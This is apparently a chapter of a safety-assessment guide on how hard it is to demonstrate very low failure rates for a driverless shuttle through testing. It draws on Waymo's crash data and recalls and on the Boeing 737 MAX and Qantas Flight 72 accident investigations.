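After n hours without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour at that confidence takes 300 million failure-free hours, and showing one below 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion. A thousand shuttles running ten hours a day would need about 82 years to accumulate 300 million hours and about 820 years to accumulate 3 billion.

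One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need almost 60% more hours. A shuttle that only just meets the claimed failure rate will probably not pass. To have a 90% chance of completing 300 million hours without a failure, a shuttle needs a true failure rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, nearly 30 times lower than the claimed rate.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses the example of New York's taxis, which had one crash involving death or serious injury per 134 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 401 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Koopman and Wagner call this figure optimistic because it assumes that the test miles are representative and that failures are independent.

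Much of the evidence that developers may offer does not meet the assumption of representative miles. For example, an operating system may have run in factories for years without a known failure, but the shuttle will use it differently, and factory staff may not have reported every failure.

### Why debugging and extra versions do not shorten the test

Aircraft engineers faced the same arithmetic problem long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would appear after 114 years on average.

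Testers usually fix the bugs they find, so they can try to estimate from the improvement how much more testing a program needs. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

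*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same slowdown in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the most troublesome bugs first, and those that remain are harder to find and less worth fixing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

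A fix can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the corrected program for a long time. Retraining a detector carries a similar risk, because training it on new pictures of wheelchair users may also change how it responds to cyclists.

Using several versions of a program shifts the difficulty to estimating how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli consider a system that takes a vote among three versions, each of which fails once every 10,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the true rate of joint failure is 10⁻⁵ per hour, engineers would probably see no joint failures in a year of testing and could mistake this for evidence of independence. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that versions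 failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli see two unappealing options, which are to relax the requirement to something that tests can show or to give up on measuring it. Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements where engineers quantify other risks. They say 10⁻⁹ per hour is not an absurd target, since it means about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they agree that nobody can demonstrate that complex software meets it. The requirement is still useful for designing the shuttle, but an assessor should reject any claim that testing alone has confirmed it.

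According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, but also states that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

### Counting evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. An assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to combine this knowledge with test results without having to state more than they believe.

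Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. If the assessor is right, the rate is ε exactly. If not, it is just above the claimed limit p, where a failure-free test is least likely to expose it. After n hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

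θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

The table applies this to a claim of 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence, taking ε as 10⁻¹⁰.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 94% | 19 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows where the method can mislead. An assessor who is already 95% confident does not need the test, so the result depends entirely on how they arrived at that figure. Proofs and reviews might justify it for a small monitor, but it is hard to see what could justify it for a learned detector, which has no complete specification. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) predicts that the method will make testing feasible only if there is already relatively high confidence in the vehicle.

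The reduction in testing also depends on having no failures during the tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to deaths per mile and compares it with an earlier calculation by RAND, an American research organisation. For one claim with no deaths during testing, prior evidence reduced the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. For a stricter claim with 43 deaths, RAND's method required almost 5 billion miles, and the conservative method required 10 to 20 times more than the alternatives. Deaths during testing are strong evidence against the very low rate the assessor expected, so the favourable prior loses most of its influence on the result.

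Remaining doubt can outweigh the claim itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study what follows when an expert is only partly confident in a claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the monitor misses at most one emergency in 10,000. In the worst case, the other 1% of the expert's belief is that it misses every emergency. The probability of a miss could then be as high as

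0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%,

which is about 100 times the claimed figure. A few hundred successful trials would rule out a monitor that always fails, but not one that fails only in fog.

Those trials must also be reasonably independent, which successive video frames of the same pedestrian are not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to dependent trials by assuming that a program has a separate, unknown probability of failing again right after a failure. The assessor should ask how the engineers counted their tests and whether any of the test evidence also went into the prior.

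### What 271 million driverless miles support

By June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

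The company has an interest in the result, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash descriptions and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

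Their judgements were subjective, and nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in those crashes had nobody inside to be injured. Even so, it is hard to imagine an error large enough to account for the difference. There is strong evidence that these vehicles crash less often than human drivers do on those streets.

Operating evidence is much weaker for the rates in the safety standards. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death. At an average of 20 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours, which gives a rate of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with a 95% interval of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. This includes crashes that other drivers caused, so it is not a failure rate for the vehicle. But even with no such crashes, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To lower that bound to 10⁻⁸ per hour, the fleet would need to drive about 6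 billion miles without such a crash.

Fatal crashes are rarer still. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' comparison were in 4,895 over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about one in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in the study could easily be luck. They would have had about six in 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not report a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison.

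The evidence on false braking is also weak. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, but the confidence interval extends from 65% less often to 3% more. In Waymo's own data, injury crashes between vehicles travelling one behind the other fell by 48%, compared with 82% for injury crashes overall. Needless braking did not necessarily cause the remaining crashes, since a car cannot prevent every mistake by the drivers behind it. Still, an assessor should ask for the number of false stops instead of relying on the overall crash rate. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, so its comparison would exclude a collision between two other cars that swerved to avoid a stationary robotaxi.

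A developer could also make the same fleet look excellent or poor through its choice of benchmark. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles, while Koopman and Wagner's figure for New York taxis is one per 134 million miles. Taxi drivers are unlikely to be 28 times safer, so the two sources probably define a serious crash differently.

### New software and new cities

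Most of Waymo's comparisons combine the miles from many software releases, so they show how the service has performed as a whole, but the assessor has to decide whether to approve the next release. A release might cover 10 million miles before the company replaces it. Human drivers would have about two serious crashes in that distance, so a release that was only as safe as they are would still have a 12% chance of having none. Crashes that cause any injury are a better test because human drivers would be in about 38 of them over the same distance, compared with about seven for Waymo at its average rate.

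Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide in advance whether a release is safe enough, and treats its crash record as a later check. This is the right order, but it leaves outsiders dependent on evidence they mostly cannot see.

The inference weakens further when the vehicles move to a new city. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction also varies, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The comparison excludes freeways and includes no city with much snow. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers could not use a program's record in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Teoh and colleagues say their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

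In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's president describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which is a fair reading of the data.

An operator can expand in steps to limit how much it risks on old evidence. If the assessor has no reason to favour one failure rate over another, a shuttle with t failure-free hours has a probability of

t / (t + s)

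of completing another s hours without a failure. After a million hours, this is 50% for the next million and 91% for the next 100,000. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report that experts at a 2024 seminar discussed a similar approach under the name "bootstrapping". The formula works only while the software and surroundings stay the same, so a major update or a snowy city should send the operator back to a smaller step.

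### Gaps that more mileage will not close

Some of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what to test. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) describes a "semantic gap", which arises when nobody can completely specify what the system should do. The shuttle's specification uses the word "pedestrian", so its testers may pass a detector that has never been shown a person in a wheelchair. The paper also describes a "responsibility gap", in which the usual conditions for holding a person morally responsible for harm are not met. If one company trains the detector, another builds the monitor and a third employs the remote operators, the shuttle may hit somebody even though each company did what its contract required.

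Burton returned to the subject with Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026. They examine why safety arguments for AI-based systems do not match those for conventional ones, and trace the gaps to the underlying causes of uncertainty in the arguments. They propose extending conventional methods within one overall framework, and expect this to go "some way" towards reducing the gaps. An assessor should therefore not treat a complete set of documents as proof that the shuttle has reached the integrity of a railway signal.

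It is also unclear how to measure progress. The experts at the 2024 seminar considered a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. A detector that finds 99.9% of pedestrians may be safe in a shuttle at walking pace and dangerous in one at 12 metres per second. The experts found no agreed way to translate between a component's performance and the system's safety, and called ISO 21448 notoriously ambiguous on machine learning. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee failure rates on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If a safety case relies on the detector for such a rate, the system needs a monitor or a lower speed, or the safety case needs to claim less.

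The people who approve the shuttle also need to follow the argument. *Understanding* (2026) argues that decision makers should understand the risks well enough to accept responsibility for them, and warns that safety cases may become detached from that understanding. Language models add to this risk because a team can now use them to produce a thousand pages that none of its members has thought through.

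### When to stop looking for hazards

In a fault tree calculation, upper and lower bounds can show the analyst when to stop. A list of hazards has no such bounds, but the rate at which the analyst finds new hazards gives some guidance.

Suppose the shuttles drive 10,000 hours with safety drivers and the team records 40 kinds of hazardous situation, 12 of which occurred only once. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking estimates the rate of new kinds as the number seen exactly once divided by the hours:

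12 / 10,000 = 1.2 × 10⁻³ per hour.

The team should expect a new kind of hazard about every 830 hours. Most will not hurt anyone, but if even one in 1,000 did, the rate of harm would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 120 times the 10⁻⁸ target. The team should keep looking for new hazards, or show that the monitor can handle situations they have not listed. The estimate depends on how finely they divide the situations, so they should fix the categories before counting.

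Sometimes the assessor can stop much earlier. The brake controller alone puts the shuttle well above 10⁻⁸, so the engineers should change the brakes before anyone spends more time on the analysis.

### A checklist for the assessor

| Question | Sign that the work stopped too early |
|---|---|
| What does the claimed rate cover? | The engineers present the 10⁻⁸ for random hardware failures as the rate for the whole vehicle |
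| Have they assessed needless braking separately? | Every hazard on the list is a missed obstacle |
| What supports the claim that parts fail independently? | They multiplied two small probabilities without testing both parts in the same bad conditions |
| Are there enough test hours for the claim? | They claim 10⁻⁸ from far fewer than 300 million failure-free hours and state no prior evidence |
| Where does the prior confidence come from? | Somebody chose it after seeing the test results, or the same test drives count twice |
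| Which software and streets produced the evidence? | Miles from old releases and other cities count in full |
| Are new hazards still turning up? | The last month of driving added several, and the team stopped because the deadline had arrived |
| What would make the operator withdraw the shuttle? | The safety case names no such event and nobody has the job of watching for one |
| Can the person signing explain the main risks? | They refer every question to the consultant who wrote the report |

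## Comparing predictions with accidents

Once the shuttle carries passengers, its engineers can compare their predictions with what happens on the road. After an accident, they need the analysis as it stood when the accident happened, so somebody should save a dated copy before anyone corrects it.

### Where prediction and outcome part

The investigator uses the saved copy to note the hazard that best fits the accident, its severity and predicted rate, the listed causes, and whatever the engineers expected to prevent harm. The investigator then reconstructs the accident from logs and recordings and compares the two accounts. The first point where they differ usually shows what kind of gap the analysis had. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends a similar comparison for particle accelerators.

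| Gap | Example from the shuttle | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Missing failure mode | The camera keeps sending the same picture, and no FMEA row mentions this | Add the failure mode and trace its effects |
| Wrong propagation path | The FMEA lists a late radar report as harmless, but fusion waits for the radar before passing on the camera's report | Correct the fusion rule and recalculate the tree |
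| Wrong assumption about people | The analysis gives the remote operator 30 seconds to notice a stranded shuttle, and it takes four minutes | Measure operators' responses under realistic conditions |
| Wrong probability | Fusion fails ten times as often as predicted | Replace the figure and look for a shared cause |
| Known risk that somebody accepted | The engineers expected some rear-end collisions after needless stops | Reconsider the decision, and check that the rate is no higher than expected |

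An accident of the last kind may reveal no error. If the engineers predicted one rear-end collision per 100,000 hours and the first occurs after 90,000 hours, the prediction may still be right. Many accidents fit more than one row. Uber's developers, for instance, knowingly accepted a one-second braking delay but also assumed that the safety driver would make up for it.

### Pilots and alarms on the Boeing 737 MAX

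Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the function involved in both crashes.

The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

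Boeing's analysts had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it should not. They rated this hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The FAA's ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so the rating allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

The rating relied on pilots recognising the problem at once and following the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that could cause MCAS to do this. On the three real flights where it did, the faulty reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

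| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the aircraft's previous flight | Countered several nose-down movements, switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Countered two movements, the first only partly, then apparently switched off the electric trim with the nose still trimmed down. It seems to have been on again about half a minute before impact | 157 people died |

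Boeing had listed the hazard, so a longer list would not have helped. The main gap was a wrong assumption about people, which rested on an incomplete propagation path. The analysis followed the sensor's effect on the tail but not on the alarms, although the pilots faced both effects at the same time.

An analyst can treat the mistake as a common-cause problem, because one faulty sensor can produce both a trim failure and several alarms. Suppose crews handle 99% of trim failures that occur without alarms but only 70% of those that come with several. If a faulty sensor causes nearly every real trim failure of this kind, the assessment should use the 70% figure, but a simulator test without alarms will give 99%.

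The NTSB drew on preliminary accident reports and did not fully explain either crash. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that it did not analyse the pilots' actions. Its finding about the assessment is still well supported, because it rests on Boeing's own documents and flight recorder data.

### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years, and its *In-flight upset* (2011) describes both the accident and the safety assessment from the early 1990s.

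The aircraft had three units that supplied data such as airspeed and angle of attack. The flight control computers normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the other readings, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. After that, they accepted the next reading without the usual check.

Unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, two minutes before the accident. The computers filtered out nearly all of them. Then one spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when the wait ended. The computers averaged the second spike, a false 50.6°, with a normal reading of a degree or two from unit 2, got 26°, and lowered the nose to prevent a stall.

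| | Airbus's safety assessment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A nose-down command that the crew cannot counteract | The same, for about two seconds |
| Severity | Hazardous | Hazardous, in the ATSB's judgement |
| Cause | Wrong angles from two units at once | Repeated spikes from one unit |
| Probability per flight hour | Below 10⁻⁹ | One event in 28 million hours, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Airbus had predicted the hazard and its severity correctly but had missed this way it could occur. The unit's manufacturer had also missed the failure mode. Its FMEA had a category called "indeterminate output", with an estimated 0.11 undetected failures per million flight hours for the angle of attack. Spikes would fit that category, but so would many other faults, and the analysis did not identify that a unit might produce repeated spikes.

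Airbus added the 1.2-second wait after a test flight in December 1991, when an earlier version of the software rejected a correct sensor because the other two were temporarily wrong. It then checked and tested the redesigned software. Its analysts considered single spikes and drifting readings, and concluded that no failure of one unit could defeat the design.

According to the ATSB, the weakness could probably have been found by systematically trying all types of input in each mode of the software, especially at the change from one mode to another. This seems a more useful lesson than simply adding spikes to the FMEA, because investigators never established what triggered the spikes, and the next unknown fault may produce a different pattern.

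The observed rate is at least 36 times the predicted one, but a single event is weak statistical evidence. If the true rate were 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of at least one event in 28 million hours would still be about 3%. The mechanism is stronger evidence against the prediction, because Airbus had calculated the probability of a different cause. The ATSB found the record consistent with the regulators' limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous conditions. The best estimate is within that limit, but the 95% interval, from about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, extends above it.

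### What carries over to a vehicle without a driver

In both cases a sensing unit sent false values that the next computer accepted as valid. The shuttle's either-or fusion has a similar weakness, since one phantom obstacle from the camera is enough to make the planner brake. The shuttle's software also contains timers. If the tracker keeps a pedestrian in memory for half a second, the engineers should inject false reports just before, at and just after the half-second mark, in case the tracker accepts any report that arrives when its memory expires.

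The shuttle has no pilot on board to correct a failure, as the Qantas captain did when he pulled the nose up, but it has a remote operator. A test of that operator should start with the original fault and include every alert it produces. If a failed clock triggers six warnings on the screen, a test that shows the operator only a stopped shuttle repeats Boeing's mistake of leaving out the alerts.

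Tracing the cause would be harder with a learned component. The Airbus rule was a short piece of written logic, so investigators could simulate the spikes and see why the computers lowered the nose. With a trained planner, they might reproduce the wrong decision without finding a rule to correct.

### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show how little outsiders can learn about the analysis behind a driverless vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, covers 3,871 vehicles that might drive at speed through construction zones on freeways. Waymo changed the software in June, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the vehicles continued to enter closed lanes in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a further update on 6 November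 did not stop this.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | | Installed new software, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June |
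| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three vehicles entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Withdrew from freeways and filed a new recall on 19 November |

The autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries. California banned the vehicles from its freeways before Waymo withdrew them nationwide, and the new recall covers 4,488 vehicles.

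According to the July report, the vehicles failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, or both. Failing to recognise the cones is a perception failure, but recognising them and entering the lane anyway to avoid something else is a conflict between two functions, which better perception would not fix. The report's cause field is blank and no earlier hazard analysis is included, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo had missed the hazard, underestimated its rate or accepted it.

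Outsiders can still test the prediction implied by the June remedy, that the vehicles could safely return to freeways. It failed for closed lanes, but measuring by how much would require the freeway mileage before and after the change. Seven vehicles entered closed lanes in one area on one day, probably because they ran the same software and met the same kind of closure. An analyst who treated these as seven independent failures would overestimate how much evidence they provide about other roads.

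Waymo's other recalls suggest a pattern of control actions that, in STPA terms, ended too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for standing water and then drive into it. The second November recall, according to Rivers, covers vehicles that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The Cruise robotaxi fits the pattern too, because it stopped before it dragged a pedestrian. The causes may be unrelated, but an analyst working on the shuttle could reasonably check what must be true before it drives on, for each reason it stops or slows down.

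### How accurate predictions are in general

A handful of accidents cannot show how often failure analysis is right. A better test would compare the analyses of many systems, including those that never had an accident, with everything that went wrong over each system's life. Diemert and Weber consider this a valid way to judge a method but difficult in practice, so researchers usually compare methods with one another instead. Studies that compare analyses with actual failures across many systems are hard to find.

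The Qantas investigation contains a small comparison of this kind, for the type of unit that produced the spikes.

| Mean time between failures | Hours |
|---|---|
| Airbus's requirement | 6,315 |
| Manufacturer's prediction | 15,212 |
| Observed in 2004 | About 11,500 |
| Observed in 2008 | About 19,600 |

The prediction was within about a third of both observed values, which is impressive for an estimate built from the failure rates of individual parts. But it did not help foresee the accident, because the unit produced data spikes on only three known occasions in 128 million hours, far too few to affect the average.

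The observed figures also leave out most reported faults. They count only units that an airline removed and in which the manufacturer confirmed a failure. Apart from the three spike events, Qantas recorded 116 fault messages from these units between 2003 and 2008. It sent the unit for examination after 24 of them, and the manufacturer confirmed a lasting fault in 12 of those cases. Switching the unit off and on again cleared many of the other faults. The ATSB therefore wants service records to include every reported problem, whether or not the part is removed.

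Pooling predictions would make a larger study feasible. Suppose researchers collect 200 failure conditions, each with a predicted rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and each system has run for a million hours. They should find about 20 events. If they find 60, the predictions are on average three times too low, even though hardly any of them could be tested alone. For conditions rated at 10⁻⁹, the expected total is only 0.2, so even two or three events would suggest that the predictions are too low. The researchers would also need to record events that match no prediction, or the study would miss the kind of gap that caused the Qantas accident.

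### Hindsight and accidents that never happened

Because of hindsight bias, people who know how an accident happened tend to overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen it. In 1992, two spikes 1.2 seconds apart were one of a vast number of patterns that engineers could have tested, though they look like an obvious test today. A simple limit on how fast the angle could change might have prevented the accident, as might several other features, but each would have complicated the software to address a problem nobody had identified.

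One safeguard is to ask what evidence existed at the time. Neither Airbus nor the unit's manufacturer had seen repeated spikes before. Boeing had more warning. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no methods for estimating how likely a given design was to lead to human error. In 2012, French investigators reported that a series of failure messages had kept the crew of Air France 447 from diagnosing their problem quickly. In 2016, after extending MCAS to lower speeds, Boeing reassessed its hazards in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. Boeing's assumption about alarms is therefore fairer to criticise than the failure to foresee the pair of spikes.

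The shuttle's operator could also test for hindsight bias directly. After an accident, it could give outside analysts the old design documents and ten possible scenarios, without saying which one occurred, and ask them to choose the three most worrying. If only about three analysts in ten choose the scenario that occurred, the accident was no easier to foresee than the other scenarios.

Accident reports also give a one-sided picture of the analysis. Suppose the analysts found 95 of 100 dangerous scenarios and the designers eliminated those 95. Every later accident would come from the remaining five, and someone reading only the accident reports would conclude that the analysis had missed everything. Few people will hear about the wrongly rejected sensor that Airbus found in 1991, because the problem was corrected before the aircraft carried passengers.

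Near misses and successful interventions reveal some of this hidden work. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* describes both as valuable because they show how protection behaves under real disturbances and where the margin was smaller than expected. For the shuttle, the engineers can count how often the monitor intervenes after a component failure. They predicted about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ such failures of the main system per hour, or ten in 480,000 hours. If the logs contain 25, the prediction is almost certainly too low, and the engineers have learned this before anyone was hurt.

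### Feeding incidents back into the analysis

If only a probability was wrong, the engineers can combine the old estimate with the new data. They first decide how much evidence the original analysis is worth, expressed as a failures in T hours. After k failures in t hours of service, the revised rate is

(a + k) / (T + t).

Suppose analysts treat a predicted failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for fusion as equivalent to one failure in 100,000 hours, and the fleet then records four failures in another 100,000 hours. The revised rate is 5/200,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If they had given the prediction ten times as much weight, the revised rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. They should therefore choose the weight before they see the data.

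This formula cannot add a branch to the fault tree. Correcting a missing failure mode or a wrong path requires changing the model, and usually searching for similar mistakes elsewhere. After the Qantas accident, Airbus reviewed how its computers processed other data from the same units and found weaknesses in several places, none of them serious. The NTSB likewise asked the FAA to have manufacturers re-examine other airliners for which they had assumed the pilots would respond immediately and correctly.

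A quick correction can leave the original assumption in place. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the 737 MAX flight manual that added a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The change still relied on the crew to find and complete the right procedure during several alarms, and the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months later.

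Airbus also began with a new procedure for pilots, issued eight days after the Qantas accident, but this one required them to switch off the faulty unit when they saw a specific fault message. When another Qantas A330 had the same failure that December, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds. In 2006, before the procedure existed, a crew with the same problem had taken 30 minutes. Neither flight had an upset, so the December flight does not prove that the procedure prevented one. Airbus later redesigned the software so that safety no longer depended on how quickly the crew acted.

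Each correction is a new prediction, and the engineers should write it down precisely enough that later events could show it to be wrong. They might predict that vehicles will enter closed lanes less than once per million miles, and decide in advance to take the vehicles off those roads if a second entry occurs within the first million. To check the prediction, they also need to record the miles driven.
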